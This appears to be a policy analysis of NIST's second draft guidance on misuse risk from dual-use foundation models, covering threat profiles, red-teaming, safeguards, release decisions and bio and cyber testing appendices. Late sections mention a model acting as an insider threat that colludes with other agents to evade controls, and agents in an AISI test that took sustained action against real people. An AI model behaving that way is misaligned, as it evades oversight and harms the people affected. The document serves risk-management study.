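Objective 3 covers *unauthorized access*, such as an intruder copying the model's weights, but not *unauthorized use*, such as a customer with a legitimate account getting the model to do something the company forbids. Theft can undo much of the developer's other work, because a thief can run the model without the company's filters, account bans or monitoring.

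The developer first considers who might want to steal the model, including its own staff, and how skilled they are. It can check its security against Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, and hire people to try to break in. It then adopts measures in proportion to the risk, such as limiting which employees can access the weights, requiring two people to act together, and guarding against large transfers of data out of the company. It keeps a summary of the evidence and the measures.

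If a model depends on secrecy to keep its misuse risk down, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough. If the developer learns that the risk of theft has grown, it should adjust or halt the work until the model is secure again. No other practice calls for halting development. This one applies during development because an unreleased model may already be worth stealing.

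Objective 4 covers measuring misuse risk by testing the model during training, after training, and as part of a product. To save money, the developer can start with cheap tests, such as questions that a computer can mark. These tests are most useful when they are easier than the dangerous task, because then failure is informative. For instance, a model that cannot write a plausible business email is unlikely to fool many employees. Passing is less informative, since many harmless models can write one. If the model passes, or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to slower and more precise tests.

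This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but if a cheap test wrongly suggests that a model is safe, the developer may never run a better one. The opposite mistake is easier to fix, because a better test can correct a false alarm. The procedure therefore relies heavily on the developer getting the model's best performance in the first round, when the developer has the least reason to spend money on doing so.

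Attackers may also have more time, money or skill than the people testing the model. In tests of ability, the developer should estimate this gap and allow for it when interpreting the results. In red-teaming, the developer can give the team advantages to make up for the gap. If the team still fails, that is fairly good evidence that the safeguards work. If it succeeds, the developer has to judge whether an attacker without the advantages would succeed too.

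The red team can test the model with and without its safeguards, and with different levels of access, to find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. This helps the developer decide how to release the model. For safety, the team may work on a harmless substitute for the real task, but the substitute must be at least as easy. Otherwise the team might fail only because the substitute was harder than the real task.

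The records for this objective include the tasks, the results, some of the test data, and the red team's resources and success. The developer also analyses how its test tasks relate to the abilities and risks it is worried about, including the uncertainties. This is again the question of validity, and the institute deserves credit for raising it in the draft.

### Deciding whether to release

Under Objective 5, the developer adds safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and estimates the *residual risk*. If it adds more safeguards later, it should consider having the red team test the model again. The developer then considers a *margin of safety* in case the real risk is higher than the estimate. Attackers keep learning after a release what a model can do and how to get around its safeguards. The institute recommends a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks but does not suggest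 a size.

The fictional company believes its safeguards remove 80 percent of the marginal risk. It allows for the real risk being three times its estimate, and it will tolerate $250,000 of expected harm a year from this threat.

| Quantity | Calculation | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without the model | 20 attempts × 5 percent × 1 million | 1.0 |
| Expected harm with the model, no safeguards | 20 attempts × 7.5 percent × 1 million | 1.5 |
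| Marginal risk | 1.5 − 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Residual risk | 20 percent of 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Residual risk with a threefold margin | 3 × 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Tolerance | The company's choice | 0.25 |

The risk, including its margin, is above the tolerance, so the company should not release the model as planned. It could add safeguards, delay the release to get a better estimate, or offer the model to fewer people. It chooses to start with customers whose identities it has checked. If this halves the residual risk to 0.05 million, the risk including the margin is 0.15 million, and the release can go ahead. The institute favours limited releases of this kind when they provide real-world evidence without much danger. But it does not match forms of release to levels of risk, and the Center for AI Policy asked for an appendix with examples.

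The company must also consider theft. Suppose that stolen weights would bring the marginal risk back to 0.5 million, and that the yearly probability of a theft is $q$. The narrower release then stays within the tolerance only if

$$3\left[0.05(1-q) + 0.5q\right] \le 0.25$$

which means that $q$ can be no higher than about 7 percent. If the company cannot secure the model that well, it has a reason to halt development under Objective 3, however good its filters are. An open release would be harder still to justify. If users can remove all the safeguards, the marginal risk is 0.5 million from the first day, twice the tolerance before any margin.

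#### How firm the numbers are

The decision to narrow the release depends on small differences. If the safeguards had removed 84 percent of the risk instead of 80, the original release would have passed. It would also have passed with a margin of two and a half, a tolerance of 0.3 million, or an estimate of 1.4 million for the harm with the model. A company that wanted to launch could make one of these changes without appearing dishonest.

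As a partial remedy, the Center for AI Policy recommends that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. The fictional company could not then raise its tolerance to 0.3 million after seeing the result. It could still choose a generous tolerance at the start or adjust its estimates, but outsiders could more easily notice a change to a figure it had already written down. The recommendation would take little effort to follow, and the institute would have lost little by adopting it.

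The 80 percent is the hardest figure in the example to justify. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that developers need studies of how much each safeguard reduces risk. Its point was about biological risk but applies generally. It suggested taking experiments that already compare people with and without a model and adding groups that use the model with different safeguards. In the example, one group would try to trick an employee without the model, another with the unprotected model, and a third with the protected one. If they succeeded 20, 30 and 22 percent of the time, the safeguards would have removed 80 percent of the model's contribution.

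Such a study is a good idea, but it would have to be large. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, about 300 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 30 percent. Detecting the difference between 20 and 22 percent would take about 6,500 per group. Better safeguards make the remaining risk harder to measure. A study also cannot show how many new criminals the model would attract.

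Murray and colleagues illustrate how uncertain real estimates are. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI, and expressed the results as expected yearly losses. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine security experts made estimates, discussed them, and estimated again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success. One expert's figure for attackers using AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts. The human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the models' estimates, a difference that a threefold margin would not cover.

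Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They still prefer modelling risk to relying only on capability thresholds, the approach that Schuett and colleagues recommended for the first draft. A company can use a threshold to decide when to add a safeguard, but not to measure how much risk the safeguard removes or judge whether that is enough. This criticism is fair, although it does not improve the available estimates. For now, the numbers are probably most useful for finding out what experts disagree about.

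An average can also hide the rare, very large harms that worry people most. A marginal risk of 0.5 million dollars a year could be an even chance of losing a million, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing five billion. The draft's definition of risk would let a company treat the two alike. The advice to leave a larger margin for severe risks helps only if the company makes that margin generous. The practices also have no rule for adding up threat profiles, although a model that narrowly passes on twenty may be more dangerous than one that narrowly fails on one.

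#### What companies do with the choice

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the safety policies that 12 AI companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them. Most of the policies also used phrases like "may consider" about major actions such as pausing development.

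The 65 criteria were demanding. They came from a risk-management framework modelled on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the framework's lead author was one of the graders. A company may also do more than its policy promises. But Stelling and colleagues found that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low scores.

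Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues worry that this could weaken standards across the industry. The draft's marginal-risk baseline has a similar problem because it counts existing models among an attacker's tools. Legal penalties may not help either. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy, which gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises.

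The institute understandably did not choose the tolerance itself, because how much expected harm people should accept in return for a useful chatbot is a political question that cannot be answered by measurement. For peanut butter, US labelling rules settle which definition of fat counts, and NIST helps companies measure the fat. But no American regulator had settled how much misuse risk was acceptable, so developers had to judge their own products against their own limits.

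### After release

Under Objective 6, once people can use the model, the developer monitors its own service for misuse and asks the companies that distribute the model to do the same. An automated system can scan for suspicious activity, with people checking what it finds, and the developer should periodically test whether the system works. The developer also decides who will respond to an incident and considers holding drills. If the weights are public, the developer may be unable to reduce access, so it should at least plan how incidents will affect its future releases.

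The developer also sets up ways for employees and the public to report problems, protects outside researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and pays rewards for finding flaws. Most of the records are policies or summaries of procedures, but the developer should also keep an internal document describing possible weaknesses in its tests and safeguards, deficiencies in its risk management, and any errors it has found in its public disclosures. The institute does not ask companies to share this document with outsiders, who would learn a lot from it.

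Monitoring matters because the company would learn little from counting successful attacks. In the example, an average of one attack a year succeeds without the model, and 1.5 succeed with the model unprotected. The yearly count would vary by more than that difference by chance, so detecting the increase reliably would take decades. The company would learn more quickly from attempts to misuse the model, including the ones its safeguards blocked.

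In *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposed a new Practice 6.6 on learning from misuse. Developers would study which misuse they catch, which they miss at first, how well they respond and why safeguards fail, then improve their methods and share the lessons. This partly repeats the draft, which already recommends periodic checks of detection systems, but it adds a review of the whole response and would make learning from failures a separate practice. That would be an improvement, since a company could follow the existing practices and still repeat the same mistake.

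The Center for Democracy & Technology was more worried about monitoring going too far, because people tell chatbots very private things. The draft mentions users' privacy, but the Center wanted it to say clearly that preventing misuse does not justify indiscriminate access to conversations. It recommended methods that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated information, which at least one major developer had begun to build. Such methods can reveal a new pattern of misuse, but they are less suited to stopping a particular gang, because the company eventually has to identify an account to do that. The draft's two-stage approach, with an automated scan before human review, is a reasonable compromise if the scan sends few innocent conversations to a person.

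The draft recommends policies that "protect and reward" employees who raise issues related to misuse. The Center for AI Policy asked for an explicit promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith. This request is slightly broader, because a safety concern might be about management or a rushed launch rather than a specific flaw in the model.

#### What the developer tells others

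Objective 7 covers three kinds of disclosure. The developer regularly publishes a transparency report on its tests, safeguards, relevant training data and decision-making, leaving out details that would help attackers. It gives other developers and companies in the supply chain a fuller account, with at least as much detail as the records for each practice. It also reports verified cases of misuse in a standard format. However, the developer shares the fuller account only "as appropriate", and a cautious lawyer could use that qualification to withhold a great deal.

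The Center for AI Policy asked the institute to clarify which documents companies should share beyond the public report. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted a stated purpose for every document, since a company's own engineers need a different form of document than outsiders do. It also suggested that developers consult the intended readers and that websites hosting models set standards for this documentation. The draft describes in some detail what the records should contain but seldom specifies who should read them, so a company could produce all of them without telling a customer or an outside evaluator what they need to know.

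The Center for AI Policy also wanted companies to report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. The case for this is strong because the theft of the fictional company's weights could raise expected harm immediately, but there would be no misuse to report until the thief or a buyer used the model. By then, other developers might have lost the chance to fix the same weakness.

### The institute's list of challenges

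The seven challenges that the institute lists near the start of the draft are a good test of its procedure. The procedure handles some of them quite well but makes little progress on others.

The institute advises companies to deal with unforeseen uses of general-purpose models by regularly updating their threat profiles, letting experts experiment freely with unfinished versions, and watching for misuse after release. This is about as much as anyone could ask, but a company can only assess the risks it has listed. Most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which suggests that this step is easy to neglect.

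The procedure uses proxy models and repeated tests during training to predict a model's abilities. Proxies work well when a new model improves modestly on an old one. They are least reliable when a model advances suddenly, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. The repeated tests are therefore the more important protection, although the institute only asks developers to "consider" testing more often.

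The procedure deals better with the fact that *a model is only one element of misuse risk*. The chain of tasks in a threat profile draws attention to the other elements, such as equipment, motives and existing defences. But a software company may know little about these. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommended that developers consult social scientists, who can study how criminals behave or how abusive images spread. In the example, the number of gangs and the frequency of their attacks affect the result as much as the model's skill at writing messages, but a machine-learning engineer may not be the best person to estimate them.

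A related challenge is that test results may not carry over to the real world. The institute asks developers to explain how their tests relate to actual risks and to compare results with the record of proxy models. This would gradually improve risk estimates if companies shared what they learned, because a single company with one or two earlier models has too little experience to work out how a test score translates into harm.

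When testers imitate attackers, substitute tasks reduce the danger, and extra help for the red team makes up for some of its disadvantages. The margin of safety has to cover the remaining gap. Nobody knows how large that gap is, so there is no principled way to choose between a threefold margin and a tenfold one.

The draft increases the demand for experts, whom developers may want to forecast models' abilities, design tests and join red teams. The Center for Democracy & Technology would go further and involve independent experts in each of the main stages, because employees have an interest in the outcome. Independence is especially valuable here because the developer chooses so many of the numbers. The Center recognised that some information about threats is too sensitive to share and proposed protections for it. However, few people understand both weapons and language models, and developers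 may already employ some of them. The draft gives government agencies a role in studying sensitive risks in classified settings, but it cannot oblige them to help any particular company.

The last challenge is that *safeguards are brittle*: a model trained to refuse a harmful request may comply if someone rewords it. The institute wants evidence that a safeguard works before a developer relies on it. It also recommends using safeguards at several stages, so that one may catch what another misses. But estimating residual risk requires a figure for how much risk the safeguards remove, such as 80 percent, and red teaming cannot establish one. It can show only that particular people failed to defeat the safeguards in the time they had.

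The Institute for Security and Technology wanted to add AI agents to the list. When agents act for people and respond to one another, their decisions can feed back into later ones, and the results may move further and further from what the person who deployed them intended. This makes it hard to decide who is liable. The draft's idea of a threat profile also fits these cases poorly, because it assumes that someone with a harmful purpose set events in motion.

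In the same comment, the Institute for Security and Technology questioned the draft's diagram of a model's life cycle, which borrows stages from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). These stages overlap and need not come in order. The institute preferred seven narrower stages, from collecting data to maintaining the finished system, so that developers could assign each safeguard to the right stage. This would make responsibilities clearer, but a strict sequence would describe developers' work less accurately, because they often go back to training after testing or release.

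The Institute for Security and Technology's most ambitious suggestion was to treat the model itself as a possible insider threat. The draft's security practices cover employees who might steal or misuse a model. The institute was concerned that a capable agent with legitimate access could depart from its assigned task, or even work with other agents to get around controls, though it acknowledged that research on this was at an early stage. Some of the existing precautions would help, such as limiting access and requiring two people to approve an action. But a model acting on its own is outside the draft's scope, which is deliberate misuse by people. The Center for AI Policy accepted that limit and asked NIST to write a companion document on misalignment and loss of control. This is probably the better solution, because developers following the draft's procedure start by asking who the attacker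 is and what they want, and they would need different questions for a model that nobody had told to cause harm.

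## How the second draft would measure chemical, biological and cyber risk

Under Objective 4, developers test their models for dangerous abilities, but the practices contain little advice about which tests to run. The U.S. AI Safety Institute put most of that advice into three appendices totaling 33 pages, more than twice the length of the practices. Appendix C is about choosing a test for any kind of misuse, Appendix D about chemical and biological weapons, and Appendix E about cyberattacks.

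### Choosing a test

Appendix C compares tests by five characteristics, starting with the setting in which the model works. The institute lists six settings but gives no prices, so the costs in the table are only a rough ranking.

| Setting | Example | What a result can show | What it leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | A public benchmark | What the model knows, and how it compares with other models | Whether anyone could act on the answers | Low |
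| Questions with tools | The model can run code or use scientific software | How well it answers with the aids a real user would give it | Long tasks with many steps | Low |
| Computer environment | The model tries to break into a practice server | Whether it can finish a digital task | Defences and people missing from the test | Medium |
| Conversation with people | An expert plays a malicious user and grades the replies | How useful the model is over a whole conversation | Whether advice that impressed the expert would work | Medium to high |
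| Physical environment | A person follows the model's advice in a laboratory | Whether the advice works in practice | The dangerous version of the task, in most cases | Highest |
| Simulated environment | A laboratory in virtual reality | Roughly what a physical test would show | Whatever the simulation gets wrong | Medium |

Evaluators also have to grade the result. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade because they have known answers, but few dangerous tasks do. An expert can judge a long set of instructions against a rubric, and a second model can do this for less money but with some extra error. The most convincing grade comes from the outcome, such as whether a laboratory procedure worked, because evaluators don't have to guess.

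Some tests measure the model working alone. Others, called uplift studies, measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The institute argues that many tasks don't divide neatly into a human part and a machine part, and that for these, only testing people and the model together gives a directly meaningful result.

Tests also differ in the conclusions they support. Finding and exploiting flaws in real software is direct evidence of what a model could do for an attacker, while beating last year's model at hacking puzzles shows only that it is probably the better of the two.

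The remaining characteristic is how closely the test resembles the misuse. In the closest match, testers carry out the real task, such as an authorised break-in at a real company. A *safe proxy* requires the same skills without the danger, such as making a harmless biological agent instead of a harmful one. Testers can also try a single step of the misuse, a task that experts think needs similar skills, or an easier task.

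Like the cheap first tests under Objective 4, these easier tasks are mainly good for ruling danger out. If an attack requires several steps, then

$$P(\text{whole attack succeeds}) \le \min_j P(\text{step } j \text{ succeeds})$$

Suppose novices using the model complete one essential step in only 5 percent of attempts. Their chance of completing the whole attack is then at most 5 percent, however much the model helps with the other steps. A high success rate on one step is much weaker evidence about the whole attack, because the attacker may fail at another step. The 5 percent limit assumes that attackers cannot get around the step, for example by hiring a specialist to do it.

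The institute does not match kinds of test to sizes of risk, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have done enough.

### Chemical and biological misuse

Few chemical and biological attacks have occurred, so developers have little history for estimating how likely one is. In Appendix D, the U.S. AI Safety Institute breaks the problem into parts that experts can study separately: who might attack, what they would attempt, and what stops them now.

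The second draft describes four kinds of attacker: governments, which may have many scientists and special facilities; an organised violent group with some money; an individual with advanced scientific training; and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The developer rates each on scientific experience, time, access to materials, and skill with models. The scenarios cover a known agent that could start an epidemic, a known agent that harms only the people exposed to it, and a new or enhanced agent.

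The institute sorts the barriers facing an attacker into technical, operational and motivational ones. Technical barriers include *tacit knowledge*, the hands-on know-how that written instructions do not convey. Operational barriers include money, equipment, and suppliers who screen their customers. Motivational barriers include the fear of getting caught and the belief that the project is too hard. A model could therefore increase the risk without teaching an attacker anything new, by making the project look manageable.

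The developer decides which scenarios to study in detail by considering how severe the harm would be, how likely models are to overcome the barriers, and the "counterfactual effect", another name for marginal risk. The institute notes that this effect varies between attackers, since some could already succeed without a model, and suggests paying particular attention to unsophisticated attackers. That is reasonable, but a big improvement for a novice can add little to the risk. For example, a fictional attacker might have to overcome both a technical and an operational barrier, with the model helping only with the technical one.

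| Attacker | Chance of overcoming the technical barrier | Chance of overcoming the operational barrier | Chance of success | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 percent, or 20 with the model | 1 percent | 0.01 percent, or 0.2 with the model | 0.19 points |
| Trained scientist | 30 percent, or 60 with the model | 20 percent | 6 percent, or 12 with the model | 6 points |

The model makes the novice 20 times as likely to succeed and the scientist only twice as likely, but it adds about 30 times as much risk per scientist as per novice. Novices would add more risk overall only if those willing to try outnumbered the scientists by more than about 30 to 1. A developer is poorly placed to know whether they do, so the institute wants government agencies to supply the threat profiles and companies to contribute what they know about their models.

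#### From questions to laboratories

Appendix D describes four types of test. Automated benchmarks consist of hundreds or thousands of questions. In assistant tasks, the model writes guidance for a specific job and experts mark it against a rubric. Experts can also question the model freely, looking for problems that the benchmarks don't cover. Uplift studies may involve work at a computer, planning an entire attack on paper, or work in a laboratory.

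The institute considers laboratory studies the most reliable, but they are expensive and can be dangerous. It also concedes that tasks easier than the real misuse are often of limited use in this field, because the best models already matched experts on many of them. This weakens the advice to start with cheap tests. If every leading model does well on a test, it cannot rule out misuse risk for any of them, and the developer has to pay for a better one.

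One alternative is a safe proxy. Another is to compare the model with a better-studied one. In the institute's example, laboratory studies have found that model A provides "sufficient uplift" for making a virus. A developer finds that model B scores much lower than A on questions about laboratory work and concludes that B's risk is manageable. That conclusion does not follow, because B could be weaker than A and still be dangerous. It would follow if the studies had found that A gave *too little* help to matter, which may be what the institute meant.

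The advice on designing uplift studies is better. The institute recommends recruiting enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, measuring speed and confidence as well as success, and testing participants' skills at the start instead of asking them how skilled they are. Laboratory studies should allow several attempts, because people often improve after failing. The institute also recommends looking closely at the best performers, who may pose a serious risk even if the average participant gains little.

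If different tests disagree, the developer should err on the side of caution, because a missed danger could kill people, while a false alarm costs money and delays useful research.

#### Sensitive results and safeguards

Publishing a test in full could help an attacker, and details that look harmless on their own might help one when combined. The institute suggests that companies can usually publish their general method, their broad categories of attacker, and how they chose their experts. They may need to keep detailed scenarios, estimates for particular threats and newly discovered routes to harm within a small group. Outsiders could then judge whether the method was sensible, but not whether the company's conclusions were right.

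Appendix D divides abilities into seven groups and places each group in one of three categories according to how much legitimate use it has. Two groups, including help with getting around security checks on suppliers, are "predominantly harmful". Four, including laboratory assistance, have important uses but could also contribute to serious harm. Only the integration of scientific knowledge, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, is in the mildest category. The developer can then set up tiers of access. A basic identity check may be enough for the mildest category, while laboratory help might also require proof that the user belongs to a research institution.

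These safeguards belong to Objectives 2 and 5, and the threat profiles and tests belong to Objectives 1 and 4. Appendix D only touches on the other three objectives, which concern theft, monitoring and disclosure. It suggests that a company may not need the strongest protection against theft of its model's weights unless highly capable attackers are part of the threat. It advises companies to monitor how people use the model and update their assessments accordingly. Its advice on sensitive results covers disclosure.

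### What Johns Hopkins asked for

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised Appendix D and proposed six changes, including studies of how much each safeguard reduces risk. The draft already asked for evidence that safeguards work before a developer relies on them, so the Center's addition was a way to quantify their effect.

The Center also wanted the institute to advise plainly against tests in which people make dangerous, transmissible agents. It feared that a company whose red team had found something alarming might feel pressure to prove in a laboratory that the danger was real. The draft says only that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes, which describes a common practice without forbidding the alternative. Objective 4 includes avoiding harm from the measurement itself, and Appendix D reminds developers to follow the rules on such research. But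 Appendix D also describes the closest match as the most reliable evidence, which an anxious developer could take as a reason to make the real agent, so the Center was right to ask for a clear warning.

The Center's request for more on accidents fits the guideline less well, because the guideline defines misuse as deliberate. The one sentence on unintentional harm in Appendix D already goes beyond that scope. A well-meaning researcher could still come to harm by following a model's bad instructions, and the Center expects such cases to make up a significant share of the problem. The guideline has more reason to cover accidents during a developer's own tests, because it prompts those tests.

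Two of the Center's points concerned *biological AI models*, which analyse, predict or generate biological sequences, structures or functions. These can be hard for non-experts to use, so the Center wanted developers to test whether a general-purpose model could help someone misuse one. The institute's list of abilities includes guiding people in using specialised models and operating them directly, though the Center thought the draft mentioned this only once, in a passage on tools. Neither passage covers how to design the test, so the request was still a good one.

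The Center also wanted the guideline to cover the largest biological models themselves, arguing that they meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Few probably do, because the definition requires tens of billions of parameters and usefulness in a wide range of contexts. The draft's threat scenarios gave the Center a better argument, because they include the design of new agents, yet a footnote excludes the specialised models that the Center considers most likely to make such designs possible. NIST was collecting comments on those models separately, and the Center asked the institute to refer to the resulting guidance.

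The remaining requests were smaller. The Center wanted companies to protect any sensitive results they share. This would fill a gap, because Objective 3 protects the model but not the findings about it. The Center also wanted a mention of extinct pathogens, although the scenario about known transmissible agents already covers them. Finally, it asked the institute to link safeguards to levels of risk. The tiers of access partly do this, but they depend on the kind of ability and not on test results, so a company that found its model made novices 50 percent more successful in the laboratory could not use Appendix D to decide what to do.

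### Cyber misuse

Cybercrime is common, and many organisations publish figures on what it costs. In Appendix E, the U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore suggests starting from the current damage done by one kind of attack and estimating how much a model would increase it. The increase can come from *automation* (each attacker attempts more attacks), *attainment* (more of the attempts succeed) or *accessibility* (more people are able to attack). In the earlier ransomware example these are the number of attempts $a$, the probability of success $p$ and the number of attackers $N$. If the damage from each success stays the same, then

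$$\frac{R_{\text{with model}}}{R_{\text{without model}}} = \frac{N'}{N} \times \frac{a'}{a} \times \frac{p'}{p}$$

where the primes mark the values with the model. The institute's example is a model that automates a task taking up 20 percent of attackers' time. Each attack then takes 80 percent as long, so attackers can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many, and the marginal risk is a quarter of the existing damage. More generally, automating a fraction $f$ of the work multiplies the attempts by $1/(1-f)$. This gives 2 when $f$ is a half, 10 when it is 90 percent and 100 when it is 99 percent. As models approach full automation, a small error in $f$ changes the answer enormously, and in practice something else, such as the supply of vulnerable targets, would set the limit.

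The institute acknowledges that real effects are unlikely to be so simple. Additional targets may be harder to break into than existing ones, while cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. For rare disasters, it returns to multiplying the harm by the increase in its probability, using experts' estimates and past cases.

Developers group attackers by motive and sophistication, for example separating government hackers from criminals, and those who build their own tools from those who use ready-made ones. They then look for each group's bottleneck. A model that writes excellent deceptive emails is little help to a group whose bottleneck is finding flaws in software.

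#### Testing attacks directly

Testers usually have to replace dangerous biology tasks with safer ones, but they can often run real cyber tasks on an isolated copy of a system. For example, they can plant flaws in software and count how many the model finds, or build a network for it to attack. In a *capture-the-flag* test, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so grading is automatic. Social engineering, which means tricking people, is harder to test because it requires human participants.

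Many capture-the-flag tasks come from competitions, whose puzzles are small, solvable and meant to be fun. The institute advises using them only to compare models. If a new model does worse on them than public models, it is probably not much better than they are at finding real flaws. A good set of tests should also have breadth, covering the range of tasks that matter, and depth, including some tasks hard enough that better models still have room to improve.

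How often a model must succeed depends on the attack. If it works 10 percent of the time, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts without consequences has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent, chance of at least one success, but only a 10 percent chance if the first failure alerts the victim. A developer therefore needs to report how many attempts an attacker would get along with the model's success rate.

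Elicitation matters in both domains, but Appendix E covers it in more detail. Evaluators can adjust the prompts and tools on one set of tasks and measure performance on another, to avoid tuning the model to the test. They should give the model the tools a human expert would have, such as a debugger or a web browser. They should also consider recording what each test cost, because extra computing power can raise scores and a criminal may not be interested in an attack that costs more than it brings in.

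#### Different safeguards

A model can refuse to help spread a chemical weapon without hindering many honest users. Refusal works less well for cyber risk, because a programmer fixing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it may ask the same question. The institute suggests monitoring accounts over time for suspicious patterns, though it admits that security researchers may look suspicious too.

Both appendices support limiting access, but for different reasons. In biology, the aim is to admit only qualified researchers. In cyber, the developer might give a model to defenders first so that they can fix their systems before attackers get it. The institute cautions that many organisations are slow to install patches and that some old systems can no longer receive them. Protecting the weights is also more pressing in cyber, since the people who want to misuse the model may be professional data thieves.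 Developers may need defences against hackers working for governments.

Controlling access to physical materials is another defence against biological misuse. For example, developers can work with companies that make DNA to order to improve how they screen requests. Software has no equivalent supplier, and an automated attack can spread without anyone acting in the physical world.

### What models could do by 2026

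In Appendix E, the institute treated models that could carry out an entire attack alone as a possibility to prepare for, and noted a shortage of tests that simulated whole networks. Both points are now out of date. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the American institute's counterpart, builds simulated networks called *cyber ranges* for models to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company.

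AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest has stronger security and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models broke through it in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. A real company may also be harder to attack, since AISI's earlier ranges, at least, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

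Under the draft's comparisons, a developer could once take some comfort from finding that its model was no better than public ones at hacking puzzles. Public models may now be dangerous themselves, so the same result shows only that the new model adds little to the risk. The advice to leave room at the top of a test was sound, but that room may run out quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the leading models were beginning to exceed the limits of AISI's cyber tests even before Zero Energy.

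Giving defenders a head start has also become harder. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. It cautions that open-weight models may not match the latest advances as quickly. If they do, defenders will have less time to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities.

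Appendix E also assumes that evaluators can test cyber abilities without harming anyone. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. The draft's advice to isolate the test therefore conflicts with its advice to give the model realistic tools, and the conflict gets worse as models improve.

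#### A laboratory trial and its second reading

The evidence in biology is less clear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, one group worked with the internet alone, and the other also had leading language models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

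The trial followed much of the draft's advice, and its results show why that advice is hard to satisfy. It was the largest public trial of its kind, but so few people finished that it could not rule out a worrying effect on completion. The data were compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Measuring intermediate steps as well as completion proved useful, because the group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

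Some people took the result as evidence that tacit knowledge was the main barrier, but bad advice from the models may explain some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis found that 56 people with models chose the right materials, a step they could do at a computer, but only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded in the laboratory. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41 percent.

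Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore no longer a reliable guide to how much current models would help a novice, and only another trial can establish how much more they would help. This is a problem for Appendix D, which suggests that developers might run laboratory studies once a year and use them to design cheaper tests. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, but by that November models had changed enough to cast doubt on whether its results applied to newer ones.

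The institute's confidence in testing people and models together also needs qualifying. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on computer-based tasks. But the models alone often did better still, because the novices did not use them effectively. A developer that tested only novices with models would have underestimated what a more skilful user could achieve.

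## What happened to the draft after January 2025

The institute never published a final version of the guidance, so the draft of 15 January 2025 is still the latest text. The administration that had asked for it left office five days after its release. A final version would have let the institute correct the parts of the appendices that newer models have made outdated.

### The new administration's first weeks

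President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Executive Order 14110 that day, along with dozens of President Biden's other decisions. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it policy to "sustain and enhance" America's dominance in AI and set a deadline of 180 days for a plan, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described what he had revoked as his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

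Executive Order 14179 also directed the president's advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The misuse guideline fell within this review because NIST (2025) had listed the first draft among its work under the earlier order. But NIST announced no decision about it. NIST updated its notice of the second draft on 4 February, two weeks into the new administration, and left the March deadline for comments in place.

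The revocation ended the first of the institute's two instructions to write guidance. The second, in the national security memorandum of October 2024, was still in force after Trump's first day because he ordered a review of Biden's national security memoranda instead of cancelling them all. NIST did not strictly need either instruction. Congress had already given it the job of developing voluntary standards and guidelines for AI, so it could still finish the guideline. The revocation did remove the Commerce Department's basis for the reporting rule, which METR had hoped would mention the guideline.

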